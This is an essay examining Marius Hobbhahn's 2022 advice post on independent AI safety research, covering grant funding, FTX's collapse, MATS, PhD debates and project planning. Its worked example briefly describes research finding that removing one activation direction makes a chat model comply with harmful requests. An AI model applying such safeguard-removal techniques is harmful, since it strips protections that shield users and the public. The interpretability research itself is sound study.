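# Marius Hobbhahn's "Some advice on independent research"

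## What is the post, and who paid for independent alignment research in 2022?

*Some advice on independent research*, by Marius Hobbhahn, is a short essay for people considering AI safety research without an employer. Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, posted it on 8 November 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on the Alignment Forum, its more technical sister site. He also posted it that day on the EA Forum, the discussion board of the effective altruism (EA) movement. EA donors and organisations paid for much of AI safety research at the time, which matters for nearly everything in the post.

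Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people overseeing them. Hobbhahn mostly writes "AI safety", a somewhat broader term that people in the field often use for the same work.

The post's main message is that independent researchers have to be much more active than people in ordinary research jobs, because nobody arranges anything for them. PhD students have supervisors and industry researchers have teams, and both learn partly from the people around them. Independent researchers have to find critics and collaborators, make a plan, and come up with their own reasons to stick to it. Hobbhahn emphasizes this by writing "you" in capitals four times in a single sentence.

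"Independent research" here means research without an employer or supervisor who sets the agenda. The EA Forum's definition covers people who have a job but do the research separately from it, with or without a grant, and arguably also small groups working together outside any institution. Hobbhahn fitted the first description, having done independent safety research alongside a PhD for about a year by November 2022, and was about to take six months off from the PhD to do it full-time. Many people had already asked Hobbhahn for advice about doing the same, some at EA Global, the movement's conference series, and some through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that put them in touch. The post is based on those conversations and on Hobbhahn's own experience, which Hobbhahn calls great. It doesn't include a survey or a count of how such projects usually turn out. Hobbhahn says that results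 vary a lot, and wrote the post partly out of worry that a bad experience puts people off.

Newcomers in 2022 usually heard of three ways into alignment research. They could join an academic lab as a PhD student or postdoc, apply to a company or research organisation such as Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research or Conjecture, or work independently, for example on an EA grant.

### How a personal grant worked

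One of the main sources of such grants was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaking fund within EA Funds. Its report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers January 2022 to April 2023, roughly the ten months before the post and the six after it, when the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million. Its earlier report *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists 34 grants worth $2.08 million for the second half of 2021. Between the two periods, the number of grants per month more than tripled while the money per month roughly doubled, so the average grant fell from about $61,000 to about $37,000.

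The same list includes grants outside alignment, for biosecurity, a forecasting platform, a science-fiction novel and a study of creatine and cognition. But Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, writes in the report that a significant portion of the grants supported individuals in AI safety research. The table supports this, since many of its entries are three-, six- or twelve-month stipends for one named or anonymous person.

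The odds were good by the standards of research funding. Bergal and colleagues put the acceptance rate at 37.4%, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections, which are applications that a fund turns down without a full evaluation. The median applicant got an answer in 29 days. But competition was growing, with the fund receiving about 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

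An applicant proposed a project and a budget, and one fund manager took charge of the application. If the manager thought the project was worth funding, they then considered the size of the stipend. Managers commonly estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where the applicant planned to live, and compared the request with 70% of that figure. If the two were close, the manager left the request unchanged. Otherwise, the manager considered raising or, more likely, lowering it. The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the amount.

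Oliver Habryka, one of the fund managers, explains the 70% as a compromise. If stipends were very low, talented people would go into industry. If they were high, they would attract people who wanted a grant because they expected little supervision and thought they could get by without much visible progress. Hobbhahn warns researchers about the same lack of day-to-day supervision.

The stipend also had to cover costs that an employer would usually pay. Parikh notes that the fund did not provide health insurance, office space, operations support, or the financial security of a full-time job. Habryka thinks self-employed people should generally get 20 to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If a stipend at 70% of industry pay has to cover those costs, it is worth roughly 50 to 58% of the industry salary. Grantees were still supposed to work full-time,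 about as intensely as they would at an organisation.

In February 2023, Joseph Bloom received $50,000 for six months to study the internal workings of a small AI model trained by reinforcement learning. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application for the fund, liked Bloom's first results and had a strong reference for him. Larsen still encouraged Bloom to apply to AI safety organisations, because he thought working at one was generally more productive than independent research. But those jobs were very competitive and Bloom might well not get one, so funding his independent work seemed to Larsen a great alternative.

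### What the grants paid for

Hobbhahn received two grants from the LTFF in 2022, one of $30,103 for AI safety research and another, in May, of $50,000 to pilot a programme that would approach promising people and nudge them into AI safety faster. In practice, the programme became a light mentoring scheme that people could fit around a degree or a job. Hobbhahn was therefore writing about independent research as someone who lived on such grants and was also paid to bring others into the field.

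Bergal and colleagues date the decision on the first grant to February 2022, but the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's page *9-month stipend for independent research on AI safety parallel to their PhD* lists an award date of 1 July 2022. These are almost certainly the same grant, since the amounts match to the dollar and the ARM Fund's *Past grants* page lists awards that the same team had recommended under the LTFF. Most likely the LTFF decided in February and July marks a later step, such as payment, but neither fund explains the gap.

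The AI Risk Mitigation Fund also gives the reasons for the award. Hobbhahn had a good record of publishing safety research as posts on the Alignment Forum, and he belonged to the German Scholarship Foundation, a highly selective programme for gifted students. The fund lists the forum posts first. A person with no safety employer and no published safety papers could still build a record that a funder would accept by writing in public.

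Other grants from 2022 show how wide the range was. The last column divides each sum by the length of the grant.

| Recipient | Purpose | Decision | Amount | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | One year of research on applications of "natural abstraction" | September | $180,000 | $15,000 |
| Anonymous | Six months to move into technical safety work through a study curriculum and a project | November | $65,000 | $10,833 |
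| Chu Chen | One year of upskilling in technical alignment | November | $96,000 | $8,000 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Nine months of safety research beside a PhD | February | $30,103 | $3,345 |
| Samuel Nellessen | Six months of self-study in machine learning and its links to neuroscience | July | $4,524 | $754 |
| Amrita Nair | Three months of upskilling to test personal fit | July | $1,000 | $333 |

Wentworth, an established independent researcher with an agenda of his own, received 45 times as much per month as Nair. Wentworth's grant was a full professional stipend for someone the fund had backed before. In late 2021 the fund managers had recommended $50,000 for six months of Wentworth's work, so the monthly rate had nearly doubled in a year. Nair's $1,000 was for finding out whether a career in alignment was plausible at all. That seems to have gone well enough, because in February 2023 the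 fund gave Nair another $5,000 to work on an experiment that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had proposed.

Several of these grants were for upskilling, meaning study and practice to build one's own skills rather than to find anything new. The sums varied widely. Viktoria Malyasova got $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how to reason and act under deep uncertainty. Chen's $96,000 was also for upskilling, and an anonymous applicant received $110,000 in June for a year of it. Where people lived, what they could earn elsewhere, and how much of their living costs they asked the fund to cover all affected the sum. The anonymous $65,000 grant in the table paid for work through a curriculum by Jacob Hilton, one of the two that Hobbhahn recommends in the post to people who mainly want to learn. The fund approved the grant in the month the post appeared.

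### MATS, the structured alternative

The LTFF also funded SERI MATS (now MATS), a programme that supplied much of what a lone grantee lacked. It paired promising new alignment researchers with experienced mentors for eight weeks. The scholars worked in a shared office in Berkeley, and the organisers often found them housing. In June 2022 the LTFF gave the programme $316,000, about eight or nine times the fund's average grant. The programme had seven mentors, including Wentworth and Hubinger, when the fund first evaluated it.

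According to Parikh's account of the grant in Bergal and colleagues, junior people previously had very few chances to try alignment research, mostly through informal arrangements that began with a cold email or a meeting at a conference. MATS offered a more regular route, but it had many more qualified applicants than places. Parikh reports that the vast majority of fellows described a positive experience.

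But MATS did not remove the need for independent research. An internship at a company can turn into a job there, and Parikh notes that MATS had fewer such natural routes into a managed position. Many fellows went on to LTFF grants for independent projects or continued with the same mentor. The autumn 2022 grant table lists several of these grants, including $50,000 to Nicky Pochinkov for six months of theoretical work, $40,000 to Jeremy Gillen to continue research started during the programme, and $100,000 to David Udell for a year. A newcomer might spend eight weeks working alongside others in Berkeley and then half a year or more without a manager, which is roughly the situation Hobbhahn's advice is for.

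### The week of the post

All of this depended on EA money, which in early November 2022 looked as if it would keep growing. Much of the expected growth came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang had founded in 2019. Investors valued it at $32 billion in January 2022, according to Euronews' *Rise and fall of crypto exchange FTX* (2022), and the next month its charitable foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give out at least $100 million and up to $1 billion in its first year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Even the lower figure is eight times what the LTFF paid out in sixteen months.

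FTX collapsed in the same week that Hobbhahn published. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2022), described the sequence in a complaint that December. On 8 November, the day of the post, Bankman-Fried called the head of the rival exchange Binance and offered to sell FTX's main trading business. Binance agreed in principle but pulled out a day later. On 10 November FTX halted trading and withdrawals, and on the 11th it filed for bankruptcy along with its affiliates, 134 companies in all. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the Future Fund's staff had resigned on the 10th and announced that they could no longer process grants.

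Hobbhahn could hardly have known any of this, and he treats an EA grant as one of the normal ways to pay for a research career. Within weeks, that assumption had become riskier. The LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022 because, according to Bergal and colleagues, less total money was available for projects concerned with the long-term future. If the fund's numerical ratings were consistent over time, the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Writing after the collapse, Habryka was unsure whether the fund should also cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talented people.

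The funding shortage lasted well into 2023. In early July, the LTFF had $992,870.53 in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the higher bar for funding.

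## When does the post say independent research makes sense?

Hobbhahn begins with an argument that it rarely does, which he calls a "perceived paradox". Independent research takes several skills at once. People working alone have to set their own agenda, know the basics of doing research, keep themselves at it, and find and correct their own mistakes. The argument goes like this:

- People who have the skills can often get a job at an existing institution.
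- People who lack them will probably do poor or inefficient research on their own, unless they have a mentor or unusual talent.
- So there are few cases in which independent research makes sense.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumptions that people who can get a research job should take it and that the aim of working independently is to produce good research. Hobbhahn thinks the conclusion is wrong. He lists five situations in which independent research is a plausible choice. In most of them, a skilled person can't get a suitable job or has a good reason not to want one.

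### The five situations

Hobbhahn thinks the most obvious candidates for independent research are people with a side project or a transition project, such as master's or PhD students whose main research has little to do with AI safety. They can already do research, so they can make progress without being experts in the field, and they aren't turning down a job to do it. He mainly has in mind projects of less than a year.

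Independent research also makes sense for people whose agenda no existing group treats as a priority. An organisation might want to hire them, but for different work. Hobbhahn gives John Wentworth as an example and saw Neel Nanda, who later worked at Google DeepMind, as on a similar path. If an agenda is new and good enough to attract funding, it is probably worth more than one person's time, so Hobbhahn advises these researchers to start mentoring others sooner or later. That could eventually lead to a new organisation.

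The assumption that a job is the better option is false for some people. Some don't want a full-time job because of their families or other commitments. Others want to stay independent so that they can live where they like, work flexibly or have complete freedom over their research. One commenter went independent to avoid moving to another city, at a time when few organisations would hire remote workers.

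The last situation is a shortage of positions. If there are more capable researchers than positions, independent research can be a way to prepare for a job. Hobbhahn hoped the shortage was temporary.

None of this helps people who lack research skills very much. Hobbhahn doesn't dispute that most of them would do poor research alone, but he thinks many of them don't need to do research yet.

### Research or upskilling?

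Hobbhahn thinks the most important question for anyone considering independent work is whether they want to do research or upskilling, and how much of each. Only research is meant to add to what the field knows. People he advises often realise during the conversation that they would rather focus on understanding and replicating existing work. Even those who want new results may be better off learning the current research first. For people who mainly want to learn, he recommends working through Jacob Hilton's or Gabriel Mukobi's curriculum, alone or with collaborators.

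Hobbhahn says upskilling and research overlap, since people learn research partly by doing it. But the choice between them changes what counts as success. Someone who spends three months replicating a known result and comes away understanding the method has a good outcome for upskilling but a modest one for research.

It also resolves much of the paradox. Paying a beginner to produce new results is probably a poor use of money, for the reason the paradox gives, but paying them to become employable might be a good one, even if their research is weak. However, the people who favour PhDs think studying alone usually isn't a good way to become employable.

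### Joseph Bloom's grant

Joseph Bloom's $50,000 grant, which Thomas Larsen evaluated for the LTFF, is a good test of the paradox because there was plenty of evidence of Bloom's skill. According to Bergal and colleagues, he had already found circuits in a decision transformer. Circuits are parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation, and a decision transformer is a type of model that learns to choose actions by predicting sequences. A reference placed Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety. Larsen also considered his topic neglected and very relevant to safety.

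Larsen doubted that Bloom would get a job, though Bloom should have been able to if skilled people usually could. Larsen did accept that a job is better when one is available, which made the independent work a fallback.

Larsen's notes also suggest how a grant can discourage someone from applying for jobs. He expected that without the LTFF's money, Bloom would first look for funding elsewhere, and would seek a research engineering job at a place like Redwood or Conjecture only if that failed. Bloom apparently preferred the reverse order, and the grant made it easier for him to skip the job applications. That matters little if the applications would have failed anyway. Bloom later received more funding, and Anthropic mentioned his work in a research update, so independent research seems to have gone reasonably well as a fallback, though we can't know how a job would have compared.

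### Wentworth's case for independence

Larsen thought organisations were generally more productive, but Wentworth had already argued in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that one kind of researcher is an exception.

Wentworth argues that alignment researchers lack both answers and an agreed way of framing the questions. He compares the field to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Wentworth is fairly sure that the existing frames aren't good enough, so he thinks the field needs people who form their own view of the key problems. That is easier without a commitment to the strategy of an existing organisation or senior researcher.

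This freedom creates a lot of work, because researchers without a shared framework have to explain their assumptions at length to get funded and to get useful criticism. They also have to read widely enough to avoid repeating failed approaches. The most common mistake Wentworth sees among newcomers is having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are, or how their own work would help with them. He tells them to start with two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? Wentworth guesses that a large majority of applicants who can answer these clearly get funding.

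Wentworth wrote mostly for people who already have the technical skills, which he thinks probably means a graduate-level education, though not necessarily a degree. He disagrees with the assumption that these people should take a job, but he isn't claiming that beginners do good research alone.

Some of the LTFF's grants fit his argument well. Oliver Habryka supported a $220,000 grant for Alexander Turner to spend a year partly on shard theory, an account of how training shapes an AI system's values. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of Turner's research, but Turner had produced more insight with that approach than Habryka expected. Habryka thought it was more important to reward work that showed he was at least partly wrong than work whose effects he was already sure of. A manager with an agenda to deliver would find it harder to take that attitude.

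How widely Wentworth's argument applies depends on how much of the field still lacks agreed frames. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for a report on the EA Forum. Technical organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established agenda, and Wentworth's argument gives those people no reason to work alone. But most of these organisations expected researchers who create new paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments.

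### The case for a PhD instead

Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI agrees that the field needs people who can set agendas, whom he calls research leads, but thinks independent research is usually a bad way to become one. He argues this in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, which he wrote with Ortega and McGowan and which mainly gives his opinions. Research leads generate research ideas, pick out the good ones and decide how to respond to the results. It typically takes around five years to get good at this.

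The argument is mostly about feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell straight away how promising it is. A student who proposes an idea every week can therefore learn every week whether it is promising and why. Independent researchers have no mentor by default and may have to wait for the experiment's results. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. Lacking a mentor matters less in areas with fast experiments. His example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which is Bloom's area.

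A PhD also comes with three to five years of funding and, with a relaxed supervisor, nearly as much freedom as a grant. Gleave concedes that a PhD does little to teach students how to judge whether a result matters for safety. He also concedes that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, though he has the impression that independent researchers may be no better off.

Several readers objected. One thought many PhDs teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud, so almost any job is better preparation than a PhD under a poor supervisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such labs, but said even mediocre programmes drill in habits such as running an experiment several times and reporting confidence intervals. He often finds these habits missing in safety research by people without a PhD or close mentoring. Another reader, who had a PhD in cognitive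 psychology and neuroscience, estimated that students spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes, which is the skill Gleave wants them to learn.

Others objected to how long a PhD takes. Gleave had said that a PhD looks much better to people who expect transformative AI in ten years, since they would have about five years left to use their training. A commenter pointed out that "within ten years" could also mean next year. Another answered that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a PhD could be worth doing if it made someone's research three times as good, even if it left them half as long to do it.

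The most direct reply is *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who started an AI safety PhD in Germany and quit. The writer argues that most academic papers have no real-world impact, and that academics lack computing power and don't know which problems matter most inside the leading companies. The writer adds that PhDs make people unhappy and take three to seven years. Like Gleave, the writer thinks fast feedback matters most for learning, but finds it lacking in a PhD, where students may see their supervisor only once a week. That is still about twice as often as Gleave's minimum, so the real disagreement is about how good the meetings are, which probably depends on the supervisor.

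Neither side recommends independent research as the usual alternative. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* lists it among the options but calls it very risky and says most people struggle with it. The writer would rather people applied for jobs at safety organisations or for fellowships, and says a PhD may be reasonable for those who can't get a job.

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written for students who would start in autumn 2025, argues that a PhD offers roughly the same freedom as a series of short grants with much more security, and that grants for independent research had become significantly harder to get. The writer suspects that even a PhD outside the top programmes is better than independent research for most people. This weakens the case for independent research for people whose agenda no organisation will pursue, since some of them could pursue it as PhD students. It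 weakens the case less for people who want to avoid a full-time commitment or choose where they live. People can also combine a PhD with independent research, as Hobbhahn did for a year.

### Was the shortage of positions temporary?

So far it has lasted, even though the number of jobs has grown a lot. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Non-technical work grew from about 100 to 500. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the organization's job board listed an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, with a record number in January 2025.

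But the number of people looking for a way in grew much faster. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, it had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). By then it had about 100 mentors per cohort, up from seven in summer 2022, and it has since moved to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026).

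Even people who get into a programme may not find a research job afterwards. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses three years of listings from the 80,000 Hours job board. Between March 2023 and March 2026, 1,571 of the AI safety and security postings listed research skills, or about 520 a year. That is one posting for every four or five fellows, and many of the postings were for policy research or senior roles. The comparison is rough, because organisations fill some jobs without advertising them and sometimes hire several people from one posting. Even so, it's hard to see how most of the fellows could find research jobs in AI safety that year.

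Rejection is also weaker evidence of low ability than the paradox implies. MATS (2026) compared several cohorts' applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. The applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort, and a coding test that predicted who got in had almost no correlation with the ratings. Mentors rated only the applicants who got in, so the applications might predict performance better across the whole pool. But some of the roughly 2,000 people who didn't get an offer in 2026 could probably do good research.

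Teichman's interviews help explain why the growth in jobs hasn't solved the problem. Organisations are short of senior people to supervise newcomers, so even those with money to spend tend to hire only people who need little supervision. In theory this suits independent researchers, who have had to manage without any. But those who have worked entirely alone lack the evidence employers trust most, which is having worked with the candidate themselves or a strong reference from a colleague they trust.

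Hobbhahn worried that independent research would become the standard answer whenever institutions lacked room, and that this would waste talent. Institutions still lack room, but the main funder of independent research, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), has closed. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers stepped back and closed it in 2026 because they had other work they considered more valuable and other funders had started to offer career-transition grants. Some of the grants they were most excited about, including grants to individuals, had also created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses the fund.

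The LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, according to EA Funds. It made 327 of them, about 40%, in the sixteen months around Hobbhahn's post, so it was an unusually good time to ask for one. No count of grants to individuals seems to have been published for 2025 or 2026. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals and started with about $1 million, but its managers mainly want to help people start new organisations. They think the field already has plenty of ways to find and train people. MATS has taken over part of the LTFF's old role. It offers fellows who show promise as independent researchers another six months of funding, usually with a desk in London or Berkeley, according to its *Summer 2022* page, which has since been updated for the 2026 cohorts. About 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got the funding.

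## How does the post advise choosing, running and judging a project?

Hobbhahn thinks independent research has uneven results because it has little structure and oversight. Most of his practical advice is about avoiding a disappointing outcome he calls the "default" path.

### The default path

Someone excited about alignment has a research idea and writes a proposal to a funder. The funder approves it because it looks plausible to a person with general knowledge of the field. The researcher makes some progress but hits roadblocks that turn out to be worse than they looked, and cuts the project's scope to get around them. The smaller version is still too ambitious, so the researcher narrows it to a subquestion. This goes better, but the grant is running out, so the researcher writes up the unfinished project and publishes it. Readers are kind about the effort and the preliminary findings,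 but the researcher feels dissatisfied and moves on to other things.

Hobbhahn introduces this story with "I guess" and gives no data, so we don't know how many projects go this way. He says he doesn't want to criticise people who have followed this path. Each step is fairly sensible when the researcher takes it. The weak point is near the start. A plausible proposal can still be far too large for one person to finish in six months, and general knowledge of the field isn't enough to see that.

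Hobbhahn says people end up here because they don't know what else they could do, or don't think they're allowed to do it. Writing to a stranger for criticism is scary for someone who doesn't feel part of the community.

### The six tips

Hobbhahn doesn't match his tips to stages of the default path, but most of them fit one quite well.

Hobbhahn suggests that researchers write a plan of two or three pages before they start, covering the goal, the concrete steps, how the project relates to other work, and its theory of change, meaning how the results would lead to a good outcome. They should then find a more senior person, perhaps someone they met at a conference or whose forum posts they have read, and ask to send them the plan. Busy people won't comment in detail, but the researcher mainly needs to know whether they think the project is worthwhile and feasible as independent research, which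 the funder may not have been able to judge.

Researchers who ask for feedback too early get comments they could have thought of themselves, but if they wait too long, they may spend weeks on a plan that a senior person could have told them wouldn't work. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, says in the interview *How I select alignment research projects* (2024) that he runs about a day of experiments, writes up the results and the motivation, and then asks people for comments. The results give people something to react to, since some ideas are hard to discuss in the abstract. He also sends out two-page plans, and says the most relevant comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it were extremely successful.

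Hobbhahn also tells independent researchers to look actively for collaborators, since most people don't announce what they are working on. Collaborators can keep a researcher motivated and help find mistakes. They should help most when the roadblocks appear, because a problem that holds up one person for a month may be familiar to another. A collaboration can be as little as a short monthly call.

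Joining a programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp provides much of this at once. Hobbhahn thinks it is almost surely better than working alone if the programme's topics overlap with the researcher's interests. He recommends applying even when the chance of getting in is low, because the benefit of getting in is large and some application questions are useful exercises in themselves.

To stay accountable, Hobbhahn recommends what he calls a product-driven approach, in which the researcher plans from the start to publish a post that answers the research question. The answer can be negative, and the post can even be a list of what the researcher tried with a report that none of it worked. Of his tips, this one most directly addresses the repeated cuts in scope and the rushed write-up. A researcher who has to answer a stated question will notice sooner that it is too big, and will still have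 something to publish if the attempt fails.

The dissatisfaction at the end may come partly from not deciding what would count as success. Independent researchers don't receive a certificate as degree students do, so Hobbhahn wants them to state their goals as evidence they will be able to show. Someone who plans to apply for jobs after six months might aim to show that they understand the frontier of their area and can contribute to it. Someone who wants several more years of funding needs to show that they have a solid plan and can carry it out.

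The last tip is to do whatever is most effective for the particular project. It is mainly a warning against wasting the first two months on someone else's idea of proper research. Hobbhahn rejects the ideas that new research is always better than replication, that people must read everything on a topic before they begin, and that they must finish every paper they start. He thinks the best strategy is often a messy mix of skimming papers and working on the project, though some projects should start with code and others with more reading.

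### When to drop a project

Independent researchers have no supervisor who might tell them to give up on a failing project, so they have to decide for themselves. Hobbhahn thinks people often give up too late. He borrows a test from grantmaking: "how likely would exploring this avenue further change your final decision?" If the answer is "not very", it's time to decide.

A small calculation shows how this works. Hobbhahn doesn't give one, and the numbers here are only illustrative. Exploring further is worthwhile if

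*chance of changing the decision × gain if it changes > cost of exploring further*

Suppose a researcher is inclined to drop a project, but two more weeks of experiments would show whether the method works. They put the chance that the results would change their mind at 10%. If that happened, finishing the project would be better than switching to their next-best idea by the equivalent of eight weeks of work. The expected gain is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 weeks, which is less than the two weeks the experiments would take, so they should drop the project now. The chance would have to be at least 25% to justify running the experiments.

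Hobbhahn says he often knows quite early that a project wouldn't be worth it even if it succeeded. The gain is then zero, so further work isn't worthwhile, however likely success is.

The gain also depends on what else the researcher could be doing, which is easy to forget in the middle of a project. Perez thinks projects often get stuck making some progress but not enough, and that a clear idea of the alternatives helps. He once paid a data company to write test questions for AI models, with a turnaround of about a week, while he spent most of his time on another project. One weekend he tried getting a language model to write the questions and ended up with hundreds of working tests. After that he had no trouble dropping the other project. He thinks switching is emotionally easier when people are moving to something that excites them more.

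The test is only as good as the researcher's estimates, and someone who has spent three months on an idea probably overrates its chances. One remedy is to make pivoting the default. Neel Nanda, who leads a MATS stream in interpretability, recommends this in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). He tells people to work in sprints of one or two weeks and to pivot after each one unless the project seems truly promising.

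Giving up too early is also a risk. In a short post from February 2026, collected in his *Notes*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Tan recommends dropping anything that isn't excellent. He makes an exception for growing pains, such as when someone is starting out in a new field. Many independent researchers are in that position, and they may find it hard to tell a bad project from the normal difficulty of learning to do research.

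### One project, done both ways

Suppose a recent graduate gets a six-month grant to replicate a published interpretability result. The original researchers found that a chat model's refusals of harmful requests depend largely on one direction in its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Removing that direction makes the model comply. The graduate wants to find the same direction in a much smaller model and then explain how training produces it.

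On the default path, the graduate spends the first month reading and setting up the code, and the early plots look right. In the second month the measurements turn out to be noisy because the small model refuses erratically. By the end of the third month the graduate still can't tell whether the effect is weak or the code has a bug, and drops the plan to study training. In the fourth month the graduate narrows the question to one layer of the model and one type of harmful request, and gets a decent graph. The grant ends two months later with a post titled "Preliminary findings on refusal in small models", which gets a few friendly comments but doesn't show whether the original result holds.

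Following Hobbhahn's advice, the graduate writes a two-page plan in the first week and sends it to three people. Two don't reply, and the third points out that very small models often refuse inconsistently and that explaining the role of training is a separate project. So the graduate starts by measuring how often several small models refuse, and picks one that refuses reliably. The results are still odd. In the fifth week, a collaborator working on a similar model looks through the code on a call and notices that the prompts lack the formatting the model saw in training.

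At the end of the second month, the graduate publishes a post, planned from the start, on whether the direction exists in the small model. It does, but removing it has a weaker effect than in the original. The graduate then has four months left and a finished piece of work to include in a MATS application. Before committing to the training question, the graduate spends a week on it, finds that it would need many expensive training runs, and drops it for something else.

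Both versions have the same roadblocks. The advice mostly makes the graduate hit them earlier, while there is still time to deal with them. It also depends on luck, since the third person might not have replied either. An invented example can't show that the advice works. The outcomes of real grantees with and without clear plans are better evidence.

### Should a project start with a planned write-up?

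Hobbhahn contrasts his approach with the more exploratory view that planning makes little sense because nobody knows what the research will find. Nanda defends that view. He tells beginners "You don't need a plan" and says it's common to spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what the plan should be. He advises researchers to try instead to learn as much as possible per unit of time, and to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. He suggests starting with two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, with no pressure to publish.

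A researcher who commits to a question before understanding the topic may well choose the wrong one, and might then spend months answering it because they promised to. Being able to publish a negative result makes this less painful, but a careful negative answer to an unimportant question still isn't worth much.

Nanda and Hobbhahn disagree less than it first seems. Nanda calls public research output a newcomer's "best credential", and thinks better of people who publish nuanced negative results than of those who oversell positive ones. His sprints also provide accountability, because a decision is due every week or two. They disagree mainly about when to settle on a question. It seems right for a beginner to explore for a few weeks and then commit, since that still leaves most of a six-month grant for the chosen project.

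Longer exploration probably needs more supervision than most independent researchers have. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026), Boyd Kane describes spending about five of the programme's twelve weeks looking for a project, while most teams apparently took two weeks at most. But Kane's team met two experienced mentors every Thursday, and often learned at those meetings that an idea had been doomed from the start. Someone exploring alone could take much longer to find that out.

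Perez also favours exploration, which he calls a "bottom-up" approach. Researchers try something that seems somewhat plausible, see what happens, and work out its importance along the way. He thinks alignment researchers underrate this, and has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading instead of running an experiment that would take an hour. But he expects a purely bottom-up approach to work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor can tell them whether their general direction makes sense. Quick experiments also don't help much on topics where the hard part is deciding what would be worth demonstrating. He is wary of projects where each experiment takes more than a day, or where the first one takes a month to set up.

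One commenter on the interview objected that choosing whatever is quick and already popular leads to "very mediocre projects" that get published but that somebody else would have done anyway. Perez replied that his approach makes sense only for people who think some existing agendas are promising and need more people. Those who think the field mainly lacks good ideas should choose projects differently. The same objection applies to product-driven research, because someone who has promised to publish has a reason to pick a safe question. Hobbhahn's plan includes a theory of change, which should help if the researcher is willing to abandon the project when they can't come up with a convincing one.

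Perez also advises junior researchers to stick to one project, because keeping up with a project takes a large fixed amount of time, which is a problem for part-time work. By his rough estimate, a first-time researcher working 20 hours a week achieves close to nothing, while one working 30 hours gets about 10 useful hours. This matters less for the experienced researchers Hobbhahn has in mind for side projects. But if Perez's estimate is right, a complete beginner with two free days a week would probably do better to spend them studying.

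### What AI assistants have changed

When Hobbhahn wrote the post, independent researchers had to do nearly all of their own coding. In *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* (July 2026), by contrast, Tan describes noting down an idea, turning it into a concrete experiment and giving an AI agent the necessary background. The agent runs the whole experiment on a rented computer and returns a report, which Tan reviews and edits. Tan can run several of these experiments in parallel.

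Execution therefore now takes much less effort, but Tan still does the planning, reviewing and editing. Reviewing takes the most time. For complex experiments, Tan asks the agent to reproduce the main result in a single file, which Tan can then read from top to bottom. Tan doesn't check every detail of exploratory work, but goes back to verify a result if later work depends on it.

The graduate's replication is well suited to an AI agent. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends agents for well-scoped tasks with clear criteria for success, such as debugging code against a reference version. If the original researchers had published their code, an agent could probably have produced a first replication in a day or two. Anthropic also advises people to spend most of their time on written instructions that set out the deliverables and context. These seem similar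 to Hobbhahn's plan, except that they are written for an agent.

Quicker experiments also change when it makes sense to drop a project. In the earlier calculation, a 10% chance of changing the decision was worth 0.8 weeks, or four working days. That didn't justify two weeks of experiments, but it would justify two days of instructing an agent and checking its work. Researchers can therefore test more unlikely ideas before giving up on them. They can also ask for feedback at the right time more easily, since they can bring a first result instead of just a proposal.

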